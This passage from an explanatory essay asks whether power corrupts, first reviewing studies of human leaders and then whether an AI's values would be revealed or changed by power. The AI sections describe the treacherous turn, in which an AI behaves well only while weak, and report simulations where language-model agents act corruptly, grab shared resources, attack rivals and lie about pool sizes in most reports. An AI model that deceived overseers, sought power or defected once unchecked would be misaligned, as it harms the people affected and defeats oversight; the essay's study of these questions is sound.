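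Other evidence suggests that selection sometimes favours kinder people. In a survey that followed 181 fraternity and sorority members for a year, communal traits were better predictors of who gained power than assertive traits were.

### Personality before and after promotion

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?*, used two national surveys that had each questioned the same people in three rounds, about ten years apart in the United States and four years apart in Australia. They selected people who supervised nobody in the first round, had become supervisors by the second and were still supervisors in the third. They matched each of these new leaders with up to two people who had remained ordinary employees and had been similar at the start in age, sex, education, pay and personality. The samples included 90 new leaders and 161 employees in the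 United States, and 431 new leaders and 818 employees in Australia.

The table shows how much more the new leaders changed than the employees did, in standard deviations.

| What changed | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Emotional stability | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Pressure of work | – | 0.27 |

The differences in emotional stability could easily be due to chance. The rise in conscientiousness is small but statistically significant, and meta-analysts have found that personality traits change by 0.06 to 0.41 standard deviations in middle and old age anyway.

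Conscientiousness isn't much of a moral trait. In Australia, people rated how orderly, efficient and disorganised they were, and an orderly person can be honest or dishonest. The American list did include "responsible". Agreeableness comes closer, since it covers words such as "caring", "kind" and "sympathetic". Li and colleagues report in a footnote that becoming a leader had no significant effect on agreeableness in either country. They don't give the estimates, but the Australian sample was large enough to reveal a change of 0.12 in conscientiousness, so a large drop in agreeableness would probably have shown up too. This counts against the view that ordinary supervisors soon become less kind, although people were again rating themselves.

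In Li and colleagues' explanation, a new leadership role is a strong situation, because bosses and subordinates expect certain behaviour, reward it and punish its absence. A new supervisor has to be organised, and after some years this becomes a habit. This is almost the reverse of the usual psychology of power, in which Sturm and Antonakis describe power as a weak situation, where people can do as they like. Both descriptions can be true of the same job, since a supervisor may have plenty of freedom in how she speaks to her staff but little choice about finishing the rota by Friday.

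In Australia, the rise in work pressure statistically accounted for the rise in conscientiousness. However, Li and colleagues measured both changes over the same years, so they can't be sure which came first. They found no evidence that people who were already becoming more conscientious were more likely to get promoted later.

A more serious problem is that they studied only people who were still leaders at the end. Suppose 100 people become supervisors, and half become more conscientious by 0.3 standard deviations while the other half become less so by the same amount. The average change is zero. But careless supervisors are more likely to lose their posts. If 40 of the improvers and 20 of the others are still supervisors at the next survey, those 60 people will show an average rise of 0.1, close to the Australian result. A study of kindness could be skewed in the same way if organisations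 dismiss supervisors who become bullies, because it would miss the people whom power changed most.

*Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2022) used a long-running German survey to compare 2,683 leaders with 33,663 other people. It examined personality up to five years before and after people became leaders. Future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable, conscientious, trusting and willing to take risks than other people.

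People also changed as promotion approached. They became more extraverted, open and willing to take risks, and felt more in control of their lives. After promotion, they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, while their self-esteem rose. According to Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren*, a German news report on the study, the traits returned to their starting level.

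This makes a study's starting point important. A researcher who first measured people just before their promotion would see them become more cautious in the job and might conclude that responsibility had caused the change. One who had started five years earlier might see hardly any lasting change. People may also change because they are trying to get power, and relax once they have it.

The fall in conscientiousness contradicts Li's results. The loss of careless supervisors from Li's samples could explain part of the conflict, as could differences in country and comparison group. The evidence doesn't yet show whether leadership makes people more or less conscientious. Neither result shows that leaders became more selfish. Higher self-esteem might contribute to the sense of entitlement that some psychologists blame for corruption, but people can think well of themselves without thinking they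 deserve more than others.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Matching people on nine characteristics leaves out anything the survey didn't measure, such as ambition. Close elections offer a better comparison. A candidate who wins by 20 votes is probably much like one who loses by 20, since rain on polling day could have reversed the result. If the winners later behave differently from the losers, their earlier character is unlikely to be the reason.

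Researchers in Zambia recruited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election and had them play games that measured reciprocity, the readiness to return what others give. They found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal. The experiment measured behavior, unlike the personality surveys, which relied on people's descriptions of themselves.

It is unclear whether the winners had become better or worse people. Politicians need reciprocity to strike deals and keep their promises to each other, but a minister who awards a contract to a donor is also returning a favour. A readiness to repay also resembles an exchange orientation more than a communal one, and in Chen's experiments the people with an exchange orientation used power in their own interests. If holding office teaches people to think in terms of favours owed, it might change the disposition that other researchers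 measure beforehand and treat as fixed. This is speculative, because returning a favour in a game is not the same as expecting one whenever one gives.

A close-election study also compares winners with losers, so the difference could come partly from losing. Someone who spent months on a campaign and lost by a few votes may feel less inclined to return favours. Experiments without a neutral group have the same problem. Measuring the candidates both before and after the election would show which ones had changed.

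The politicians who had won were also in office when they played the games, so they may have acted as their job required and returned to their earlier behavior once they left it.

### What a former leader could show

The positions differ most clearly in what they predict about people who no longer have power. The table shows what each should predict for someone who behaved more selfishly in office than she had before.

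| Position | After she leaves | If she gains power again |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people for the worse | Stays more selfish than she was before office | Starts out selfish |
| Power brings out existing traits | Returns to her old behaviour once she depends on others again | Behaves much as she did the first time |
| Power strengthens whatever is on her mind | Keeps the habits of the job until new ones replace them | Depends on her new surroundings |
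| The meaning and security of the role decide | Changes as soon as the role ends | Depends on how she sees the new role and how safe it is |

The top row describes a lasting change of disposition. Someone who thinks that power only loosens a person's restraint while she has it can still believe that power corrupts, but would expect her to recover after losing it.

Li and colleagues deliberately excluded former leaders. Berg (2020) followed candidates for the Swedish parliament over the long run, including people who had left it, but studied their incomes in *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*. Her work shows that researchers can follow people after they leave office. They would also need to measure conduct, such as how former members treat employees or whether they follow lobbying rules.

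Even with such data, a former leader's behaviour would be hard to interpret. A retired president may have money, staff and famous friends, so she depends on other people much less than she did before entering politics. If she stays selfish, office may have changed her, or she may still have enough power to do as she likes. A factory supervisor who goes back to the assembly line would be a clearer case, because she loses the independence that came with the job.

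Former leaders may also look worse than current ones because voters removed selfish politicians first, even if losing power has no effect. Term limits reduce this problem because they remove good and bad politicians alike. Researchers could also follow candidates who narrowly won or lost until all the winners had left office, then give both groups the same test. They would have to include winners who resigned in disgrace to avoid repeating the problem with Li's samples. If the groups differed while the winners held office and still differed years later, holding power probably had a lasting effect.

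### From supervisors to rulers

Acton was writing about popes and kings. Li and colleagues counted anyone who supervised anybody at work as a leader, and the people Anderson and colleagues followed were about 38 on average. Very few people in either group can have had the kind of power Acton meant.

More power may bring more change. When Li and colleagues repeated their American analysis using the number of people each leader supervised, they found significant rises in both conscientiousness and emotional stability. But it is risky to extend that trend to rulers. In their account, supervisors become more conscientious because other people can reward or punish them for how they do the job. A dictator has nobody above him and can punish anyone who complains, so he may face little of that pressure.

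Power may also change behavior suddenly. In the earlier example based on Bendahan's model, a promotion lowered one leader's guilt from 12 to 9, but he behaved as before because his guilt was still greater than his gain of 5. A second promotion of the same kind would lower his guilt to 6, and his behavior would still not change. A third would lower it to 3, and he would take everything he could. A researcher who followed him through the first two promotions would see no effect on his behavior and might reasonably expect none from the third.

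In the imaginary firm, nine of the ten directors were selfish after two rounds of promotion. A head of government may have come through many more rounds, and even a weak preference for selfish people at each one can add up. There are also so few heads of government that researchers could hardly find large enough groups of caring and selfish ones to compare. If most heads of government behave badly, outsiders can't tell whether great power would have corrupted caring people, because they may seldom reach that office.

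## Whether an AI's values would be revealed or changed by power

Nobody has seen an AI hold the kind of power Acton wrote about, so the evidence on what one would do with it comes from arguments and from simulations in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, play officials, neighbours and kings. An AI's "values" here are its lasting tendencies to act in certain ways, like a person's dispositions, whether or not it wants or feels anything.

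Suppose a model shares money evenly with strangers in every test its developers run. A company then puts it in charge of paying suppliers, and it starts to underpay the ones who can't complain. Power may have revealed its values, if it was always inclined to keep as much as it could and shared in the tests only because the developers were watching. Or something may have changed its values after the tests, such as further training that rewarded it for saving money.

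Training may also have left a model's values undetermined. If the developers rewarded even splits in thousands of small games, the model could have learned either "share evenly" or "share evenly in small games". Both rules would have earned the same rewards, so chance might have decided which one it learned. In that case, power would expose a gap in the training rather than a value the model had been hiding.

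### What power can alter in a model

A language model's response depends on its weights and its input. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that developers adjust during training, and the input is the text the model receives. When a company moves a model from answering emails to approving payments, the weights usually stay the same. The input changes because it now describes a different job, and the model's options change because its output can now trigger payments.

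A human supervisor's brain changes with every day at work, so she could gradually harden in the way Kipnis described, but holding power doesn't change a model's weights. If the company took the job away, deleted any notes the model had kept and repeated the original tests, the model would share as it did before, apart from random variation. Such a recovery would be evidence that power had not changed a person, but it is guaranteed in a model with fixed weights, so it can't show whether the model had been hiding its values or its training had left a gap.

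The useful question about such a model is how it generalises to situations unlike those in its training. Developers could train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points. The training probably determined this behaviour if every version underpaid the suppliers once it was in charge, but probably not if only half of them did.

However, a model's weights do not always stay fixed. Suppose the company keeps training the model on its results as a manager. If giving orders raises output faster than persuasion does, the training will make orders more likely. This resembles Kipnis's account of how supervisors come to rely on their powers, but it doesn't depend on what the model thinks of the workers. Because the new tendency would be in the weights, it could persist after the job ended.

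Memory and reflection can also change how a model behaves. Many AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) keep notes and read them later. A note that a certain supplier never complains could affect hundreds of later payments. A model might also conclude on reflection that one of its rules is pointless. If it saves that conclusion in its notes, the effect lasts until somebody deletes them, and it may last longer if the conclusion ends up in training data.

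An AI could also help build its successor, and pass on its values or alter them, deliberately or by mistake. Values could then drift from one system to the next even if no single system changed. In all these cases, power gives an AI more opportunities to change, but something else has to cause the change. Unlike a human ruler, who can't retrain his own brain, an AI that controlled its own training could strongly influence what it became.

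### Human mechanisms that an AI might lack

In a post dated 14 October 2008 and later discussed in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, offered an evolutionary explanation of corruption. In his account, ancestors who used power to get more mates and more food for their children left more descendants, so humans evolved to enjoy power and exploit it. But nobody would support a rebel who announced such selfish aims. A young revolutionary therefore sincerely believes that the old rulers are corrupt and that he will do better, and only learns that he enjoys power once he has it.

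This explanation combines Acton's view with Ingersoll's. Power makes people in general behave worse, as Acton said, but it does so by bringing out a tendency they already had. An AI did not evolve in a tribe, so if Yudkowsky is right, it need not have this tendency.

His argument removes one reason to expect corruption in an AI, but there are others. Language models learn from text that humans wrote, including a great deal about tyrants, and could imitate what they have read without enjoying power at all. Control over money and people is also useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to seek it. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?* adds that rulers have random ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men say so. An AI whose assistants always agreed with it could make the same mistake. (The evolutionary story is also untested,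 and Yudkowsky allowed that readers might call it a just-so story.)

Several mechanisms that psychologists use to explain how power affects people have no established counterpart in an AI. Maner and Mead's leaders seemed to fear losing their position when it was insecure. Nobody has established that a model feels fear, although a system with a goal might hold on to power because it needs power to reach the goal. People also restrain themselves because they depend on others for pay, friendship and approval. A model depends on its developers, who can retrain it or switch it off, but this will restrain it only if it takes that into account. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky attributed hypocrisy to a sense of deserving one's power. A model can write that it deserves a promotion, but it can write almost anything, so this is little evidence that a sense of deserving power guides its choices.

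Experiments on people therefore can't show that power would corrupt an AI, or that it would bring out the best in one.

### What good conduct without power can show

Even without any of these feelings, an AI could behave well only while it was weak. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario he called the treacherous turn, in which an AI understands its situation and has goals that conflict with those of its developers. While it is weak, it cooperates and behaves just like an AI with good values, because open resistance would lead the developers to shut it down or retrain it. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

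This is the claim that power reveals values in its purest form, with calculation in place of fear. How much it should worry anyone depends on how often an AI with bad values would give itself away. Let p be the probability, before any tests, that an AI has good values, and let q be the probability that one with bad values passes all the tests. If an AI with good values always passes, then after a pass the probability that its values are good is

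p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose an AI is as likely to have good values as bad ones, and a good AI passes every test. If a bad AI also passes every test, the probability of good values stays at one half however many tests the developers run. If a bad AI independently slips up in one test out of ten, its chance of passing 50 tests is about 0.5 per cent, and a clean record raises the probability of good values to 99.5 per cent. If instead nine bad AIs in ten can hide their values perfectly and the tenth can't hide them at all, even a perfect record raises the probability only to about 53 per cent. Good conduct while an AI is weak is therefore strong evidence of good values only if a bad AI would probably have slipped up.

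Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes a related problem that doesn't require deception. It distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which give an AI a real chance of successful "rogue" behaviour such as taking control from humans. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs and try again if it fails, but a single failure on a dangerous input might be irreversible. They therefore have to use training on safe inputs to get good behaviour on dangerous ones, which they can't safely test.

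Carlsmith thinks there is some hope of predicting how an AI would behave with power it has never had. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the Moon without rehearsing the riskiest part. And an AI only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

The comparison with Bob slightly overstates how well we can predict an AI's behavior. We know a great deal about how people treat their friends, including many people who had the chance to kill one, but nobody has similar experience of AIs with great power. Predictions about people can also fail when power is involved. In Bendahan's experiment, most leaders who gained power acted selfishly at least once, although hardly any had said beforehand that a responsible leader should.

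Carlsmith lists several reasons the problem is harder for AI. Developers may not be able to tell whether complicated work is honest, so they may unknowingly reward lies. They may also be unable to train away bad behaviour that they do recognise. Nobody can test an AI in situations that don't exist yet. The AI may actively mislead its testers, who can't easily read its reasoning from its weights. Safe tests also become scarcer as AI improves, because a sufficiently persuasive system might be dangerous even to talk to.

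AI researchers have a large advantage over psychologists because they can test a model in an enormous number of situations quickly and cheaply. They can also change one detail at a time and see what difference it makes.

### If power strengthened good values

The idea that power amplifies dispositions also has an optimistic reading. If developers give an AI sound values while it is weak, those values should show more strongly as it gains power. An AI that is mildly helpful as an assistant would become very helpful as a manager, because it would face fewer obstacles.

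The human evidence offers only limited support for the idea that power would improve an AI. The usual explanation for why power might improve people is that they lose fears and inhibitions, which an AI may never have had. Power can also multiply the effects of a value without strengthening it. Suppose an AI cares slightly too much about how quickly patients leave hospital and slightly too little about how they feel. In one hospital, this flaw might annoy a few people. If the AI ran a national health service, the same flaw would affect millions.

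Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a more modest case for optimism. It argues that safety will depend mainly on an AI's motivation to reject rogue options, not on whether it cares about the same long-term outcomes as humans. Such an AI would resemble a person who refuses to steal whatever the benefits. Its motives would only have to keep it from going rogue in the dangerous situations it actually faced. They would not have to be particularly human or improve with power. The essay concedes that this doesn't answer every standard concern.

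Some evidence suggests that current models lean against taking power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models from American and Chinese developers to help shift power. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce another party's power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take another party's power for oneself. This order held for all 24 models. They also refused more often when the power belonged to a whole society (41.3 per cent) than to an individual (13.8 per cent).

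When a user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that the models would refuse to help it take power roughly doubled, while the odds that they would refuse unrelated requests rose by only about 40 per cent.

These tendencies would be useful if they carried over to a model's own conduct. But Martorell and colleagues measured how models respond to other people's bids for power, and a model might treat its own chances to gain power differently. Refusal may also reflect general caution, since the models that refused most requests about power also tended to refuse most requests unrelated to it. Even with outright power grabs, the average model helped about three times in four.

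### Whether the model or the institution matters more

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, March 2026) reports an experiment that put language models in charge of simulated governments. Each agent represented an institution, such as a treasury or parliament, with its own goals and authority. The researchers compared three forms of government. The "communist" one concentrated power in a small executive, the "socialist" one had an elected legislature and a constitutional court, and the "federal" one separated power between branches. These were simplified templates, not models of real countries.

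Another model then searched the transcripts for corruption. The table shows the share of runs in which it found at least one clear offence, such as bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism. Each combination had 8 to 12 runs. The numbers after Qwen, a family of Chinese models, are model sizes in billions of weights. The averages are simple averages of the published figures.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Average |
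|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 74% | 57% | 72% | |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the model, except where a model was corrupt in every run. This holds for Claude and GPT-5-mini, but not for the whole table. The two models' averages differ by 26 percentage points, while their combined average ranges from 15 per cent under the socialist template to 51 per cent under the federal one. Across the whole table, averages range from 23 to 100 per cent between models, but only from 57 to 74 per cent between governments. Without Qwen 4B, which reached 100 per cent under every government, the range is still 70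 points between models and 21 between governments.

The researchers suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm weak institutions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than Qwen 4B, a small model, and was much less corrupt, so something other than capability must explain much of the difference, possibly how each company trained its models.

The best institution may also depend on the model. GPT-5-mini did worst under the communist template, while Claude did worst under the federal one, even though the federal template separates powers. With so few runs, part of this could be chance. The federal template also had 28 agents, while the others had 21 and 23. A run counted as corrupt if the judge flagged even one passage, so longer transcripts gave the judge more chances to find something.

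The experiment can't show that power corrupted any of these models, because it had no comparison group of agents without authority. The agents also may not have committed all the offences. The judge's instructions include fuel syndicates bribing transport officers as an example of corruption, and an agent could produce a passage like that by describing crime in its imaginary country. Human annotators broadly agreed with the judge about which passages contained corruption, but that doesn't show whether the agents themselves were corrupt.

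### Equals, bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) included a comparison in which no agent had more power than the others. Four agents running on the same model shared a pool of $120 over 12 rounds. In each round they took money from the pool, and whatever they left doubled, up to a maximum of $120. Together they could therefore take $60 a round, or $15 each, indefinitely. If they left less than $12, the pool collapsed.

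Each agent's score in a round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. An agent that took $12 gained $4 but reduced everyone's share by $3, so it ended up $1 better off and each of the others $3 worse off. Taking more always raised an agent's score in the short run, but it could destroy the pool.

In one version, all four agents were equals who could each take up to $30. In another, one was a boss who chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In a third, a king also chose last but could take everything left. In the fourth, the king first told the others how much was in the pool, and could give a false figure. The table shows the average number of rounds the pool survived, over five runs, for six of the 11 models.

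| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The institution affected how long the pool lasted. Across these models, the average was 11.5 rounds among equals, 8.2 with a boss and 4.5 with a king. But once there was a king, the model mattered just as much, with the pool lasting anywhere from 1 to 12 rounds depending on the model.

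Five of the six models behaved indistinguishably among equals but very differently under a king. Similarly, students with different dispositions in Guinote's five-token experiment gave similar amounts until they had power. Some of the models' contrast between settings could be an artefact of how they were tested. No pool could survive longer than 12 rounds, so differences between models among equals may not have shown. A greedy king could also empty a full pool alone, whereas a greedy equal couldn't, so a king could do more damage with the same disposition. And because all four agents in a run used the same model, greedy peasants (the king's subordinates) may have contributed to some of the collapses.

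Ignorance of what was sustainable explains little of this behaviour. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test of 50 questions, yet it let the pool collapse after one round when one of its agents was king. The word "king" doesn't seem to have been responsible either. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral names such as "Agent D", GPT-4o-mini's leader took 98 per cent of what the others had left, compared with 96 per cent under the original titles. GPT-4o's leader took 30 per cent both times. This counts against the idea that the models were imitating greedy kings from stories, though a model could recognise a familiar kind of situation without the titles.

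### What a limit on power can hide

With a boss, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both kept the pool going for all 12 rounds. With a king, GPT-4o's pool always survived and GPT-5's never did. Someone who tested only bosses, and checked only whether the pool survived, would have thought the two models equally safe. This is a small example of Carlsmith's problem, because the boss's limit made the test safe and GPT-5's result did not carry over to a leader without a limit.

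A more careful tester would have noticed a warning sign in how GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, the most it could, while each worker took about $9. Together they took about $57, just under the $60 that the pool could replace. The pool survived because the boss's take was capped, not because the boss showed restraint. GPT-4o's boss took much less until the last round. In this case the behaviour that mattered was visible on a safe input, and nothing suggests that GPT-5 was hiding it.

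GPT-4o's kings come closer to the pattern Bostrom described. They took about $15 to $20 a round for 11 rounds, then about $75 in the last, so their earlier restraint was poor evidence of what they would do at the end. A king who takes $75 in the last round gains $6.25 and costs each of the other players $18.75.

The model's weights were the same in rounds 11 and 12, but in round 12 its input included the fact that the game was about to end. In round 11, one king's stated reason for holding back was to sustain the pool and maximise long-term payoffs. In round 12, its reasoning was that sustainability no longer mattered. This was not a treacherous turn in the full sense, because the model had never concealed that its restraint depended on the future, and anyone who had read the earlier explanation could have predicted the later choice.

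Power was not the only reason for the switch either, because the peasants made the same argument in the last round. But they almost never took more than a fair share, though each could have taken up to $30. The same model, with the same stated aim, was much greedier as a king. It is unclear whether power caused this difference or the peasants got the arithmetic wrong.

Borah found that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones, taking $17.40 in the first round compared with an average of $18.16 among 19 people. But the people played only once. They had no future rounds to protect, so the fairer comparison is with the last round, when GPT-4o's kings took about four times as much as the people did. (The comparison also contains an error. It gives the amount that GPT-4o-mini's peasants left in the pool as $15.20, although the king then took $72.60 from it.)

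Models that showed restraint with money were not necessarily honest. In the version where kings reported the size of the pool, GPT-4o, as king, gave a false figure in all 40 rounds. Across the six models, 108 of 115 reports were false. Most kings understated the size of the pool, which would encourage the others to take less. A model can therefore seem well behaved on one measure and badly behaved on another, which may surprise a developer who has measured only one.

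### Values that came from a prompt

Unlike those two experiments, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) deliberately varied the models' values. It simulated communities of 25 agents, nearly all running on GPT-4o, that worked in three factories and needed about one unit of resources a day to stay alive. Agents could send messages, give each other resources or attack. An agent with three more units than its victim had about a 95 per cent chance of success, and one with three fewer had about a 5 per cent chance. A successful attacker took everything the victim had and removed the victim from the community. An attacker lost nothing if the attack failed, so agents had little to fear except revenge.

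The researchers gave agents written instructions to prioritise or disregard one of ten basic human values. These included power, defined as control or dominance over people and resources, and benevolence, or care for the people around one. In most of the 312 simulations all the agents received the same instruction, and in others only some did.

Agents told to value power betrayed and deceived others more often (both correlations were 0.87), and those told to disregard it did both less often. In communities where agents disregarded benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. One agent sent a weaker neighbour deceptive messages before attacking it.

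Surprisingly, benevolent agents were more sycophantic, and agents who valued power also cooperated somewhat more. Communities were also more fragile in one respect when agents disregarded power. The gap between the size at which a population settled and the size below which it collapsed shrank from 19 agents to about 11, compared with about 5 when agents disregarded benevolence. An AI that valued power less would therefore not necessarily be better for its group.

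Assigned values explained the differences between these communities because almost everything else was the same. The experiment can't show whether these values matter more than the model or the institution, since the main runs varied neither. (A check with a Mistral model gave broadly similar patterns.) It also doesn't show whether power amplifies values. Richer agents had more power to attack, so the researchers could check whether the assigned values affected rich agents more than poor ones, but they don't report this.

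A written instruction is also a weak substitute for a disposition, because it is part of the input and its effect ends when someone removes it. It is closer to one of Guinote's cues, which made an idea more accessible for a few minutes, than to a character that someone has had for years. Zhang and colleagues say that their method produces temporary biases in behaviour, and that their results don't support claims about a model's underlying safety.

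### Whether role-play measures values at all

The students in Bendahan's experiments took real money from real people, but a model playing king in Borah's game gains nothing and harms nobody when it empties an imaginary pool. It may only be trying to play the game well. Borah's prompts encouraged neither greed nor cooperation, but they gave every agent the formula for its score, and a model could easily treat a high score as the task. Similarly, an agent in the simulated governments may have written about corruption because it seemed to fit a political drama.

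But companies also give their agents roles through written instructions. If a model empties the pool whenever it plays a king with a scoring formula, it might do something similar as a purchasing manager with a savings target. How a model behaves in a role is good evidence of what it will do in similar roles, but weaker evidence of its values, which should hold across different roles and wordings.

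By that standard, Borah found something like a stable difference between two models. GPT-4o-mini emptied the pool with both neutral and royal names, at every level of randomness he tried. GPT-4o usually sustained it in the same conditions. But Zhang and colleagues could push GPT-4o towards cooperation or betrayal with an instruction about values. These results are compatible, because a model can have a reliable default and still behave differently when its instructions change. If so, what a powerful AI does may depend as much on who writes its instructions as on the values it acquired in training.
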